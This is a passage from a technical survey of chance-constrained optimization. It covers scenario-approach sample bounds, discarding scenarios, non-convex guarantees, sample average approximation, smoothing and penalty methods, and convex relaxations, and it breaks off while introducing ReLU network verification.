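A rule that involves only a few of the d variables can need fewer scenarios than d suggests. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017) study such rules in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*. In production planning, for example, the stock level in week three depends only on orders placed before then. They define a rule's support rank as the number of independent directions it restricts in the space of decisions, and prove that this rank can replace d in calculating how many scenarios the rule needs. If the margin in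 the running example were one of 100 variables in a larger plan, its rule would still need only 90 scenarios, while the simple sample-size rule with d = 100 would require 4,185. They sample each rule separately, with its own ε_i and confidence, so a planner who needs a joint guarantee has to add up both the violation levels and the risks of a misleading sample.

### What the theorem assumes

The constraint must be convex in x for every value of ξ, but it can depend on ξ in any way. The solution must also be unique. If several decisions are optimal, a fixed tie-break rule, such as choosing the one with the smallest norm, is enough.

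The guarantee requires each sampled problem to have a solution. When an optimal solution may not exist because the objective can keep improving as decisions grow without bound, Campi and Garatti's bound still limits the probability that a solution exists and is unsafe. This is a weak guarantee if solutions are rare. If only one sample in a thousand yielded a solution, a β of 0.001 would be compatible with every one of those solutions being unsafe.

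Schildbach and colleagues state that both the scenarios and the future case must be independent and come from the same distribution. This is the assumption most likely to fail. Engineers who verify controllers often choose the sampling distribution themselves, for instance by picking states at random from a robot's operating region. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that ε then measures the fraction of the state space in which violations are tolerated. The guarantee could therefore hold even for a robot that violates the constraint most of the time, if the robot spends most of its time in that fraction.

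A decision can also change the distribution. If a utility builds more capacity and lowers its price, demand may rise. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies this case. It draws scenarios under one decision x, uses them to choose another decision y, and bounds the violation probability of y under the distribution that x produced. Adopting y may shift the distribution again, and the bound does not cover the new distribution unless y equals x.

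### Discarding scenarios to recover some of the cost

Collecting more scenarios makes the solution safer but worsens its objective value. With 1,000 draws in the running example, the largest draw is typically about 3.20, almost twice the exact margin. The planner therefore ends up with a worse plan than with 90 draws, despite having more information.

The remedy is to discard some scenarios and correct the bound for it. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the theorem to solutions found after removing part of the sampled constraints. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies the method to estimates of the states a system can reach. An algorithm removes k scenarios, each of which was holding the solution back, and the planner solves the problem with the rest. The result has a violation probability of at most ε with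 confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β.

The sum now runs to k + d − 1 because the discarded scenarios count as well. The factor in front accounts for choosing which scenarios to discard after seeing the data. It equals 1 when d = 1, but 92,378 when d = 10 and k = 10.

With 1,000 draws, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the planner in the running example may discard the 34 largest. The 35th largest is typically about 1.82, only 10% above the exact margin. This takes eleven times as many draws as the original 90. Schildbach and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the solution converges to that of the exact chance-constrained problem as the number of discarded scenarios grows. Choosing the best k scenarios to discard is the same combinatorial problem that made the exact version hard, so in practice a greedy algorithm chooses them. A poor choice worsens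 the objective value but leaves the guarantee intact.

Skipping the correction is dangerous. Suppose the planner has 90 draws, removes the largest as an outlier and still claims 99% confidence. The probability that the margin is too small is then 5.7%. If the planner removes the five largest, the probability rises to 71%.

### Judging the solution after the fact

A problem with many variables may have very few support scenarios. Campi and Garatti later developed a "wait-and-judge" theory that uses this. The planner solves the scenario program, counts the scenarios that determined the solution, and computes a bound from that count instead of from d.

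Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present an open-source toolbox that does this for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs. It looks for a support list, a set of scenarios that reproduces the solution by itself and from which no scenario can be dropped. The size of the smallest such list is the complexity of the solution. For complexity k, the bound on the violation probability is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

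(β/N) Σ_{i=k}^{N−1} C(i, k) t^{i−k} = C(N, k) t^{N−k}.

The gain can be large. One of their benchmarks plans a robot's path with 118 variables and 500 scenarios. At β = 10⁻⁶, the original theorem could only bound the violation probability at about a third. A single scenario determined the path, so the toolbox certified a bound of 4.0%. In a power-dispatch benchmark with 120 variables and 150 scenarios, however, the complexity was 34 and the certified bound was 45%, which is too high to be of much use to a grid operator.

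The flexibility loosens the bound even when the complexity equals d. In a benchmark with two variables, 100 scenarios and complexity 2, the toolbox gives 20.9%, while the original theorem gives about 15.4%. More importantly, the planner can't know in advance how many scenarios will be enough. A planner who sees 45% and keeps adding scenarios until the figure is acceptable is testing repeatedly, and has to divide β among the attempts.

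The bound depends on how many support scenarios the toolbox counts. For convex problems, it starts from the constraints with non-zero dual values, which the solver computes anyway and which show where relaxing a constraint would improve the objective value. It checks that these scenarios reproduce the optimum, then tries to remove them one by one, solving the problem again each time. If several support lists exist, for instance because the data contain duplicates, this search may miss the smallest. The certificate remains valid in that case, since a longer list gives a higher bound. Counting too few scenarios, however, makes the certificate too optimistic. Wooding and colleagues warn that this could happen if a future parallel version let several solves share the same variables, so that one overwrote another's results.

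### Problems that are not convex

Without convexity, the number of support scenarios can exceed d by any amount, and the original theorem can fail completely. Suppose a courier company has 1,000 cheap routes, each blocked on any day with probability 0.06, independently of the others, and one expensive route that is never blocked. It takes the cheapest route that was open on all 90 recorded days. The only decision variable is the route's number, so d = 1, and the convex formula gives 99% confidence that the chosen route is blocked at most 5% of the time. But each cheap route has a 0.4% chance of being open on all 90 days, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of them was. The company then picks a route that is blocked 6% of the time, so its risk of an unsafe choice is 98% rather than the claimed 1%.

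For a finite list of options, the union bound repairs this. It requires 1,000 × 0.95^N ≤ 0.01, which 225 days satisfy. Continuous decisions need other tools. One is bounds from statistical learning theory, which measure how flexible the whole family of decisions is, but Campi, Garatti and Ramponi consider them conservative in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (2018). They instead solve the problem first and then count the constraints that determine the solution. They show a problem in the plane in which removing any one of six constraints changes the solution, although d is 2. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of such constraints has no finite limit.

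Their theorem needs no convexity, and it covers any fixed procedure that turns scenarios into a decision satisfying all of them. If k scenarios are enough to reproduce the decision, then with confidence 1 − β its violation probability is at most

1 − (β / (N·C(N, k)))^{1/(N−k)}.

With 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 5.4% for k = 6 and 7.7% for k = 11. In the courier example, every cheaper route must be ruled out by a day on which it was blocked, so the support list grows with the number of routes rejected. If the list contained 20 of the 90 days, the theorem would give a weak but valid guarantee, at β = 0.01, that the chosen route is blocked at most 54% of the time.

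The bound has since become tighter. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti, 2024) reports that the main wait-and-judge results remain valid without convexity. The toolbox's equation then applies and lowers the two figures above from 5.4% to 3.1% and from 7.7% to 4.0%.

The sharper result holds only for procedures that meet three consistency conditions, which Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) set out in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*. The order of the scenarios must not affect the decision. If the decision already satisfies some new scenarios, adding them must leave it unchanged, and if it violates any of them, adding them must change it. An exact optimiser with a tie-break rule meets these conditions in an ordinary minimisation problem. Peng and colleagues studied games in which one player minimises a payoff that the other maximises. They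 found that the sharper result no longer applies to the globally optimal outcome when the players' strategy sets are not convex, so they used the looser 2018 bound instead.

### The cost of finding a small support list

All these bounds improve as the support list gets shorter, but finding the shortest list is hard. According to Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, the only known general method is to try all 2^N subsets of the N scenarios and solve a non-convex problem for each. The usual substitute is a greedy search, which leaves out one scenario at a time and keeps it out if the solution stays the same. This requires solving the problem N more times. Checking only the constraints that the solution touches, a shortcut from convex problems, is unreliable for non-convex ones. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness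 certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, point out that a scenario may belong to the support list even if its constraint is slack at the solution, because it rules out a better decision elsewhere.

Bounding the list in advance instead can be far too pessimistic. For unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power plants to switch on and when, Geng and colleagues report that loose bounds require 1,000 to 10,000 times more scenarios than necessary.

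Gallo and colleagues found a fast method for a common type of problem, in which randomness affects only the limits. The rules then have the form g(x) ≤ b(ξ), with q rows. Unit commitment fits this form if the plants' output must cover an uncertain demand in every hour. For each row, the planner finds the scenario with the tightest limit. These scenarios, at most q, determine the set of acceptable decisions, however irregular g is. Counting them takes almost no time and gives a certificate for every decision that satisfies the sampled rules, including one from a solver that stopped early.

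The method also gives a sample size in advance, because q replaces d in the original theorem. A schedule with 24 hourly demand limits needs at most 1,513 scenarios for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, regardless of the number of plants. The certificate can be higher than necessary, since the chosen schedule may satisfy a new scenario that would have excluded other schedules. In tests on Spanish electricity demand, Gallo and colleagues found that this had only a limited effect.

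### How a valid theorem ends up attached to an invalid claim

The simplest way to lose the guarantee is to use too few scenarios. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) designed a controller that predicts a system's behaviour directly from recorded data and must keep the outputs within limits for a set of sampled prediction errors. For a model of a Boeing 747, the problem has 961 free variables. They openly state that the simple rule requires 19,497 scenarios for ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, but their experiments use 50. For a two-tank water system, the rule requires 3,797 scenarios and the experiments use 20.

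In simulation at the edge of the permitted range, the aircraft controller never broke a limit in 200 time steps, while the standard version did so 82 times. In the simulated tank experiment, the number of violations fell from 397 to 40. But the theorem does not guarantee these results. When N is smaller than d, the binomial sum includes every possible outcome and equals 1, so the theorem allows any violation probability. A bound calculated after the fact would not help much either. Even if only three of the 50 scenarios determined a control action, the certified bound at β = 10⁻⁶ would be about 40%.

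A second gap in the same work is that the guarantee covers only the distribution of stored prediction errors. The controller draws its scenarios from a store of past errors, 400 of them for the aircraft, and Zieglmeier and colleagues prove their bound for new draws from this store. An error larger than any of the 400 has probability zero under that distribution, however likely it may be in flight. Drawing more scenarios from the store brings the solution closer to one that is safe for the stored errors but adds no information about larger ones.

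Consecutive errors may also be correlated. Zieglmeier and colleagues therefore keep only errors far enough apart to be treated as independent, which for the tanks meant every third one. Ignoring correlation can greatly understate the risk. Suppose the 90 evenings in the running example come from nine spells of weather, each with ten evenings of identical demand. The planner then has nine independent draws, and the probability that the margin is too small is 0.95⁹, or 63%, instead of 1%. No theorem covers the adaptive version of the controller, which keeps replacing old errors with new ones as conditions change, because the errors no longer come from one fixed distribution. The adaptive controller broke the limits 11 times, compared with 97 for the standard one, and some of its violations came just after the noise increased, before the stored errors reflected the change.

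Retuning on the same scenarios is harder to notice, since every run looks correct. A planner may solve the problem with several penalty weights, or several versions of the cost, and keep the result that looks best. Each run has its own risk β of an unsafe solution, and the choice may favour the run that went wrong. The toolbox therefore applies the union bound to all the settings a user enters. In one of its examples, four settings with β = 0.1 each leave an overall confidence of 0.6. A planner who expects to try 1,000 settings can keep the overall risk to at most 10⁻⁶ by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ for each, which adds only about 276 scenarios under the simple rule at ε = 0.05. But the planner has to fix the list of settings beforehand. If they think of new cost functions after seeing each solution, the correction would have to cover everything they might have tried, and a fresh set of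 scenarios is usually the better choice.

Finally, the theorem for convex problems concerns the optimal solution, but practitioners often use whatever their solver returns. Other decisions that satisfy the same scenarios may be unsafe, as Nemirovski's warning about the sampled set implies. In a non-convex problem, a local solver may stop at any of many such decisions. The theory of Campi and colleagues covers a local solver if its output satisfies every scenario and running the same procedure on the support list alone gives exactly the same output. This rarely helps with neural networks trained on sampled constraints, because removing one training scenario usually changes all the weights slightly. The support list then contains all N scenarios, and the bound is 1.

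## Sample averages, smoothing and penalties: approximations that need a margin to be safe

The scenario approach requires a decision to satisfy every sample, so the solution becomes more cautious as the planner collects more data. Sample average approximation (SAA) avoids this by letting the decision fail on a fraction α of the N samples. The planner solves

minimise the cost of x subject to g(x, ξ_i) > 0 for at most αN of the N samples,

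and the solver chooses which samples to give up. Dumouchelle and colleagues describe the method as widely used. The obvious choice is α = ε, which simply replaces the unknown violation probability with the observed frequency. That choice gives no guarantee for any fixed number of samples.

### What happens when α equals ε

Suppose the planner in the running example has 100 draws and ε = 0.05, and so lets five draws exceed the margin. The smallest such margin is the sixth-largest draw. It falls below 1.645, and is therefore unsafe, exactly when at most five of the 100 draws exceed 1.645. Each draw does so with probability 0.05, so the probability of an unsafe margin is

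Σ_{i=0}^{5} C(100, i) 0.05^i 0.95^{100−i} = 0.006 + 0.031 + 0.081 + 0.140 + 0.178 + 0.180 = 0.616.

The planner's violation probability therefore exceeds the 5% limit about 62% of the time, and exceeds 10% about 6% of the time. With more data, the violation probability converges to 5% but does not reliably fall below it. With 1,000 samples, it is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%, and the chance of exceeding 5% is still 54%. With 10,000 samples, it is typically within about 0.2 points, and the chance is 51%.

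The same binomial sum is also a lower limit on the probability that the true optimal decision satisfies the sampled constraint. When it does, the SAA solution costs no more than the true optimum. Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, solve ten independent SAA problems with α = ε and take the lowest cost. Each cost has a chance of about one half or more of being a lower bound on the true optimum, so the lowest cost is a lower bound with confidence 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 99.9%. In this respect, SAA with α = ε behaves more like a relaxation than a safe approximation.

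### Leaving a margin between α and ε

To obtain safe decisions, Luedtke and Ahmed set α below ε. Take a decision whose violation probability is above ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded variables can stray from its mean, this decision fails on only αN samples or fewer with probability at most exp(−2N(ε − α)²). If there are K possible decisions, the union bound shows that no unsafe one passes, with confidence 1 − β, when

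N ≥ ln(K/β) / (2(ε − α)²).

The result covers every decision that passes, whereas the scenario theorem covers only the optimal one. A planner can therefore stop the solver early or use a simple heuristic to choose which samples to give up.

For 1,000 samples, ε = 0.05, 99% confidence and a single candidate decision, the formula gives α = 0.05 − √(ln 100 / 2,000), or about 0.002, so the planner may allow 2 violations. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. The exact binomial tail allows 34 violations, because a decision that fails 5% of the time has just under a 1% chance of failing at most 34 times in 1,000 samples. The planner in the running example could discard the same number of scenarios, because ruling out the margin 1.645 also rules out every smaller one.

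Most problems give the optimiser more freedom, and the margin between α and ε has to grow with that freedom because the optimiser will favour decisions that happen to fail on few of the samples. With 1,000 candidate decisions, the exact tail and the union bound allow 22 violations. For a convex problem with ten variables, Campi and Garatti's correction for discarded scenarios allows 9.

If x is continuous, K is infinite, and Luedtke and Ahmed need two further conditions. The function g must not change faster than some rate L as x changes, for any ξ, and the sampled rules must hold with a little slack, g(x, ξ_i) ≤ −γ. They can then cover the decisions with a finite grid. For d variables in a region of diameter D, a sufficient sample size is

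N ≥ (2/(ε − α)²) · (ln(1/β) + d ln⌈2LD/γ⌉ + ln⌈2/(ε − α)⌉).

For ten variables, ε = 0.05, α = 0.025, β = 0.01 and a slack of LD/1,000, this comes to about 272,000 samples. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) also sets the sampled level below the target, and advises readers who care more about optimality than safety to choose a different level.

### Violation rates on fresh data

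Luedtke and Ahmed did not follow their own formula in their experiments because it requires too many samples. In one of their test problems, the task is to choose which of 1,000 sets to buy to cover 200 random requirements. At ε = 0.05, α = 0.025 and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 558,000 samples. A version that counts the possible requirements instead of the possible decisions requires about 115,000. They used at most 10,000 and then checked each solution.

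They could compute the violation probability exactly for the covering problem. For the other problem, in which 40 suppliers ship goods to 50 customers with random demand, they tested each solution on 250,000 fresh draws and counted it as safe only if an upper confidence bound on its violation probability was at most 5%. Each row below summarises ten runs with a target of 5%.

| Problem | Share of samples allowed to fail | Samples | Average violation probability found | Safe solutions out of 10 |
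|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | 5% | 1,000 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Covering | 5% | 10,000 | 4.4% | 8 |
| Transport, low variance | 3.6% | 5,000 | 5.5% | 0 |
| Transport, low variance | 3.6% | 10,000 | 4.9% | 8 |
| Transport, low variance | 3.0% | 10,000 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Transport, high variance | 3.6% | 7,500 | 5.3% | 0 |
| Transport, high variance | 3.0% | 10,000 | 4.3% | 10 |

The transport results are worse than the one-variable example suggests. Solutions that failed on 3.6% of 5,000 samples failed on about 5.5% of new cases, and Luedtke and Ahmed report that setting α equal or close to ε produced no safe solutions even with large samples. But with a margin of two percentage points, 10,000 samples were enough in all ten runs of both versions, which is far fewer than any of the formulas require.

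### The integer program and its tolerances

To count violations, the solver needs a binary variable z_i for each sample, which is 1 if the decision may fail on that sample and 0 otherwise. The constraints are

g(x, ξ_i) ≤ M z_i for every i, and z₁ + … + z_N ≤ αN,

where M is a number so large that the rule has no effect when z_i = 1. The transport problem with 10,000 samples took up to 30 minutes to solve, even with a formulation tailored to its structure. Li, Jiang and Jiang (2026), in *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach*, still describe the integer approach as generally limited to problems of moderate size.

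Geng and Xie warn that a large M can cause numerical trouble, which can affect safety. If the solver treats any z_i below 0.00001 as zero and M is one million, a sample counted as satisfied may break the rule by up to 10 units. The planner can detect this by evaluating g(x, ξ_i) directly for every sample and recounting the violations.

Solvers also accept constraints violated by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁶. This hardly matters if g has a smooth distribution, but it can matter a lot if many outcomes lie exactly on the limit. If demand is exactly 100 units with probability 0.2 and never higher, a capacity of 100 never fails, while a capacity of 99.999999 fails one time in five. The slack γ in Luedtke and Ahmed's theorem protects against this as long as it is larger than the solver's tolerance.

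### Smooth stand-ins for the indicator

Binary variables become impractical when the model is nonlinear. A common alternative is to replace the indicator with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from about 0 to about 1 near the limit. This removes the integer variables, so ordinary nonlinear solvers can handle the problem. As with the convex bounds, the replacement is safe if the curve is never negative and is at least 1 at every violation, however small.

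The ordinary logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^{−z/s}), fails this test because it equals one half at the limit. Suppose a decision violates a constraint by 0.01 with probability 0.08 and otherwise satisfies it with a margin of at least 1. With s = 0.1, the curve counts each violation as only 0.525. The smoothed estimate of the violation probability is then about 0.042, so the decision passes a 5% cap even though it violates the constraint 8% of the time. Doubling the curve makes it safe, since it then equals 1 at the limit, but large violations count almost twice.

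Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, use a less wasteful curve,

ψ(z) = max(2(1 + μ)/(μ + e^{−τz}) − 1, 0).

The sigmoidal approximation equals 1 at the limit for all positive values of μ and τ. It exceeds the indicator by at most 2/μ for violations, and for safe cases only within a distance ln(2 + μ)/τ of the limit. Raising both parameters brings it arbitrarily close to the indicator. Unlike the convex bounds behind CVaR and Bernstein, it can approach the exact chance constraint, but the resulting problem is non-convex. Its slope also grows with τ and its curvature with τ², and solvers eventually break down. Cao and Zavala start from the CVaR solution and sharpen the curve in stages. In a crop-planning problem, this reduced the gap to the optimal cost from 11.5% to 1.1% before numerical instability stopped further progress.

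*Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019) uses a symmetric curve that does not bound the indicator. It smooths the (1 − ε)-quantile of g instead of the violation probability, because the probability is nearly flat wherever violations are very rare or very common, which misleads the solver. In a small test with no bounds on x, a standard solver wrongly reported that the probability version had no solution nearby, but solved the quantile version in six iterations. Smoothing also removes the kinks where a local solver can get stuck, which individual samples create in the boundary of the acceptable set.

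A symmetric curve can still err on the safe side. It counts safe cases just inside the limit as partial violations and violations just outside it as less than whole ones. If the density of g falls as it crosses the limit, as in the tail of a normal distribution, more cases lie just inside than just outside, so the curve overestimates V(x). This helps to explain why Peña-Ordieres and colleagues could use smoothing to offset the optimistic bias of SAA. They report that smoothing gave better objective values than the integer version, with less variation between samples, and that the solutions remained acceptable on fresh data. If failures cluster just beyond the limit, as in the logistic example, the curve underestimates V(x).

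Even a curve that lies above the indicator bounds V(x) only if the planner knows the curve's true expectation, so an average over samples needs its own correction. Cao and Zavala designed a gas flare from 2,000 scenarios, with a 5% limit on the probability of excessive radiation. Their final design kept radiation within the allowed level in 95.1% of scenarios, apparently the same ones used to optimise it. Even on 2,000 fresh scenarios, a design with a true violation probability of 5% would do at least this well more than 40% of the time, so the true probability for their design could be slightly above 5%.

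The solver's tolerance adds to the bound. If the solver accepts an expectation of up to ε + 10⁻⁶, the guarantee becomes V(x) ≤ ε + 10⁻⁶. The extra 10⁻⁶ is negligible at ε = 0.05 but doubles the permitted risk at ε = 10⁻⁶.

### Penalties in the objective

A penalty method removes the constraint and adds a charge for violations to the cost. Suppose each unit of margin in the running example costs 1, and the planner minimises

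x + w·E[max(ξ − x, 0)].

A slightly larger margin costs 1 per unit and saves w·P(ξ > x) per unit, so V(x) = 1/w at the optimum. A weight of 20 gives a violation probability of exactly 5%. But if the price of a unit doubles and the planner keeps the same weight, that probability doubles to 10%, and the solver still reports success. Larger problems usually have no such formula, and Ovalle and colleagues note that weights that produce a desired violation rate are often difficult to find. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts similar weights, called Lagrange multipliers, during training.

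A low average penalty is weak evidence that the violation probability V(x) is low, because max(g, 0) is close to zero for small violations. A rule that fails by 0.001 half the time has an average penalty of only 0.0005. The planner can fix this by starting the penalty before the limit is reached. The hinge max(1 + g/t, 0), which also underlies CVaR, starts at g = −t and is at least 1 for every violation, so its expectation is an upper bound on V(x).

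With this charge, a finite weight can give a guarantee. Suppose the planner knows a decision x₀ that always stays at least t inside the limit and costs at most R more than any other decision. The charge for x₀ is zero. If the solver returns a decision x, optimal or not, whose total of cost and penalty is no higher than that of x₀, then w times its expected charge is at most R, and so V(x) ≤ R/w. For R = 100, guaranteeing V(x) ≤ 5% this way requires a weight of 2,000, and guaranteeing V(x) ≤ 10⁻⁵ requires ten million. Chen and Luedtke (2019), in *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse*, warn that such high weights can make a problem ill-conditioned, meaning small numerical errors can greatly change the solution.

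Exact penalties recover the solution of the constrained problem with a finite weight. Li and colleagues apply one to SAA. If five of 100 samples may fail, the sampled constraint requires the sixth-largest value of g to be at most zero, and they penalise any amount by which it exceeds zero. Under regularity conditions, an optimal solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised one once the weight passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the solution of the penalised problem can violate the constraint. Planners rarely know the threshold in advance, so algorithms of this type raise the weight step by step.

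An "exact" penalty method is exact only for the sampled problem. With α = ε, a perfect penalty method would reproduce the SAA margin, which is unsafe 62% of the time in the running example.

Squaring the penalty makes the problem smoother, but no finite weight is then large enough to reach the safe margin of 1.645. Minimising x + w·max(1.645 − x, 0)² gives x = 1.645 − 1/(2w), so with w = 10 the violation probability is about 5.5%.

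### Why planners use these methods anyway

The main argument for these approximations is that their solutions cost less. In the high-variance transport problem, the best safe solution from the scenario approach cost 0.87% to 1.6% more than the best ones from SAA, depending on SAA's margin. In the covering problem, the scenario approach's solution cost 420 and SAA's cost 414 at ε = 0.05, compared with 419 and 400 at ε = 0.1. Cao and Zavala's flare cost $149,284 when it had to satisfy every scenario, $121,170 with CVaR and $109,488 with their sigmoid approximation.

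These savings depend on how much risk the planner can accept. Cao and Zavala also optimised the controls of a wind turbine, a problem with 5.5 million variables that was far too large to solve with the integer version. When peak loads could exceed a threshold in half of all cases, the sigmoid produced 8.9% more power than CVaR. When they could exceed it in only 5% of cases, neither method produced more power than requiring loads to stay within the threshold in all 230 scenarios.

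The other argument is that a planner can restore the guarantee afterwards by testing the finished decision on samples not used to choose it. The test's bound is valid however the planner found the decision, so a poor choice of α, smoothing curve or penalty weight can only make the decision fail the test. Luedtke and Ahmed tested each transport solution at 99.9% confidence. By the union bound, a planner who tests ten solutions this way and keeps the cheapest one that passes can still claim 99% confidence.

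Luedtke and Ahmed recommend this route for limits such as 1% or 5%, where a violation is undesirable but tolerable. For extremely small ε, the test needs too many samples, and they do not expect SAA to be practical either. Safe approximations can still produce a guaranteed decision at levels such as 10⁻⁶ if their assumptions about the distribution hold.

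## Convex relaxations: when a looser problem gives a proof and when it gives an unsafe answer

A planner can relax a problem by allowing more decisions, and a verifier can relax it by considering more ways in which a finished system could fail. Allowing more decisions lets in unsafe ones, but considering more failures makes the check stricter, so the real system is safe if it passes. Either way, a relaxation can only prove that something does not exist. If the lowest objective value in the larger set of decisions is 100, no safe decision has a lower value. If the larger set of possible outcomes contains no failure, the real system has none either.

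Readers can't tell from the word "relaxed" whether an approximation errs on the safe side. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability that a noisy system leaves its safe region within T steps. The method searches for a barrier function B, which assigns a non-negative number to every state. B must be at most γ at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region, and its expected rise per step must be at most c. The system then stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (γ + cT).

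The expected rise is hard to compute when the noise distribution is unknown, so, according to the abstract, the problem "can be relaxed into a chance-constrained optimisation problem". However, the condition in the theorem is stricter than the original. With probability at least 1 − ε, the rise must stay below c by a margin ν. If B never exceeds M, the remaining cases add at most εM to the expected value. A margin of ν ≥ εM/(1 − ε) offsets that, which is about 0.0101 at minimum for M = 1 and ε = 0.01. Every solution therefore also meets the original condition, so this "relaxation" is a safe approximation.

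### Allowing more decisions

Suppose demand for electricity has 100 equally likely values ξ_i, and ε = 0.05. The exact integer program again has a binary variable s_i for each value, which is 1 if capacity x must cover ξ_i. The program requires x ≥ s_iξ_i for every i, and the s_i must add up to at least 95. The standard convex relaxation lets each s_i take any value between 0 and 1.

If demand is always 100 megawatts, the smallest safe capacity is 100. The relaxed problem sets every s_i to 0.95 and returns a capacity of 95, which is only 5% too low but leaves the company short every evening. Now suppose demand is 100 in six cases and zero in the other 94. The company may fall short in only five cases, so the smallest safe capacity is again 100. The relaxed problem sets the six s_i to 1/6 and returns a capacity of 16.7. This is far too low, but it fails only 6% of the time, barely above the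 limit. We therefore can't judge how unsafe a relaxed decision is by how far its capacity falls below the smallest safe one.

A planner who already knows one safe decision can use the lower bound to work out the most that a better one could save. If the known decision costs 105 and the relaxation proves that no safe decision costs less than 100, further searching can save at most 5. Xie used stronger relaxations in this way to show that a heuristic's solutions were within 4% of the optimum in every test problem.

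A simple way to strengthen the bound is to solve the problem for each outcome alone and sort the resulting costs. A planner who may give up five outcomes must satisfy at least one of the six most expensive, so the sixth-highest cost is a lower bound. In both electricity examples, this bound equals 100, the true optimum. Xie also studied quantile cuts, which are inequalities based on the same reasoning. In 27 test problems, adding these cuts reduced the gap between the relaxed bound and the best known solution from between 464% and 1,497% to at most 43%.

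Applying such cuts repeatedly converges to the convex hull of the safe decisions, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For a linear objective, the minimum over the hull equals the true minimum, so the relaxation becomes exact. However, finding a quantile cut that the current solution violates is NP-hard in general, so this method does not avoid the difficulty of the original problem. Recognising an exact relaxation is much easier. If the relaxed solution satisfies the original chance constraint, it must be optimal, because no safe decision can have a lower objective value.

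### Recovering a decision from the relaxed solution

When the relaxed solution is unsafe, the planner has to repair it, and the repair determines what guarantee remains. Xie's method for covering problems multiplies the whole relaxed decision by a constant.

In the relaxed problem, the shortfalls 1 − s_i average at most ε, so at most a fraction 2ε of them can exceed one half. For all other outcomes, the relaxed decision covers at least half of the requirement, so doubling the decision covers it in full. The doubled decision has a violation probability of at most 2ε and costs at most twice the optimum. More generally, a planner who accepts a violation probability of σε needs to multiply the relaxed decision by at most σ/(σ − 1), which is 1.5 for σ = 3 and 11 for σ = 1.1.

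Keeping the original level ε may require a factor of εN + 1 when there are N equally likely outcomes. For 100 outcomes and ε = 0.05, this factor is 6, which is exactly the factor required in the example with six high-demand cases. Xie proved that a well-known way of tightening the relaxation does not improve these worst-case factors. In practice the method does much better, because it searches for the smallest factor that works. In a portfolio problem with 50 assets and 100 scenarios, a factor of about 1.3 was enough, with almost no increase in the violation level.

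Scaling up a solution works in a covering problem because increasing the variables never violates a constraint. Most problems lack this property. Suppose a car must pass at least 1 metre to the left or right of a post to keep the probability of hitting it below 5%, and should swerve as little as possible. If x is the car's sideways position relative to the post in metres, the task is to minimise x² subject to x² ≥ 1. The acceptable positions form two separate sets, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1.

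A semidefinite relaxation replaces x² with a new variable X and requires only X ≥ x², which is a convex condition. The relaxed problem is to minimise X subject to X ≥ 1 and X ≥ x². Its minimum is 1, which is also the true minimum cost. But every x from −1 to 1 attains this minimum, so the relaxation can give the exact cost and still return x = 0, which steers the car into the post.

We can read x and X as moments, the mean and mean square of a randomly chosen position. Passing on the left or right with equal probability gives a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Both positions are safe, but their average is not. The planner can recover a safe decision here by picking one of the two positions at random. In larger problems, the relaxed moments may not match any mixture of safe decisions, so a decision drawn at random needs its own safety test.

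The relaxed decision is exact when X = x². Adding a small term that favors the left, such as 0.1x, to the objective being minimized makes x = −1 and X = 1 the only solution, which the planner can use directly. With several variables, the relaxed decision is exact when the matrix of first and second moments has rank one. Including higher moments tightens the relaxation but enlarges the matrix. For ten variables, the matrix has 11 rows with moments up to second order, 66 with moments up to fourth order, and 286 with moments up to sixth order.

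### Considering more failures: neural network verification

A network verifier takes a trained network, a set of possible inputs and a rule for the output, and searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce, it may raise false alarms, but it cannot miss a real failure. Finding no violation therefore proves that the network follows the rule for every input in the set. This proof can also support a probabilistic guarantee. If the input falls inside the verified set with probability at least 1 − ε, the network breaks the rule with probability at most ε.

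Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute y = max(z, 0) from a weighted sum z. If z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of this function has a kink at zero. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle, defined by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two neurons a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The network outputs a + b, which never exceeds 2. Each neuron can reach 2 by itself, so a verifier that bounds them separately obtains an upper bound of 4. The triangles give

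a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

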